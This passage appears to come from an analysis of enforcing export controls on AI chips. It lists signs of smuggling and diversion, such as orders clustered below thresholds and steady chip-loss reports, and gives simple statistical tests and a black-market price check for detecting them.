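| Fleets cluster just below the threshold | Buyers are splitting or limiting orders | Suppliers sell standard sizes, or honest buyers want to avoid paperwork |
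| Random checks of dismissed alerts find diversions | The threshold is too high | A few unlucky draws |
| Inspections just above the threshold find almost nothing | The threshold is too low | Inspections deter diversion, or miss it |
| Many new buyers appear after a rule change | Smugglers are setting up shell companies | The market is growing |
| Reported chip losses stay just below the alert line every year | An operator is removing chips slowly | Its chips fail unusually often |
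| The queue of cases grows faster than the staff | The limit is out of date | Alerts have temporarily increased |

Clustering is fairly easy to test. Suppose 30 fleets are within 10% below the threshold and 10 are within 10% above it. If each fleet were equally likely to fall on either side, 30 or more of the 40 would be below the threshold about once in 900 tries. An agency should also compare the pattern with data from before it introduced the threshold, because chips come in servers of 8 and racks of 72, which also create clusters.

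If more than 18% (p*) of a random sample of dismissed small-fleet alerts turn out to be real, inspecting such alerts would have been worth the cost. The sample has to be reasonably large. Three diversions in 20 checks would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so the agency couldn't tell whether to lower the threshold. Finding none in 300 checks would suggest a rate below 1%.

Losses that are too steady can reveal slow diversion even if they never reach the alert line. A medium fleet that normally loses 9 chips a year would lose between 15 and 17 in only about 4% of years. If its true failure rate were 16 a year, it would reach the alert line of 18 in about a third of years. Four consecutive reports of 15 to 17 are therefore a good reason to ask what happened to the chips reported as failed.

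Prices in China give a rough check on the whole system. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026. This could mean that enforcement is limiting supply, since plentiful smuggled chips should push prices down. But demand could also have risen without any drop in smuggling, because Downing describes renting abroad and buying compliant cards as increasingly difficult.
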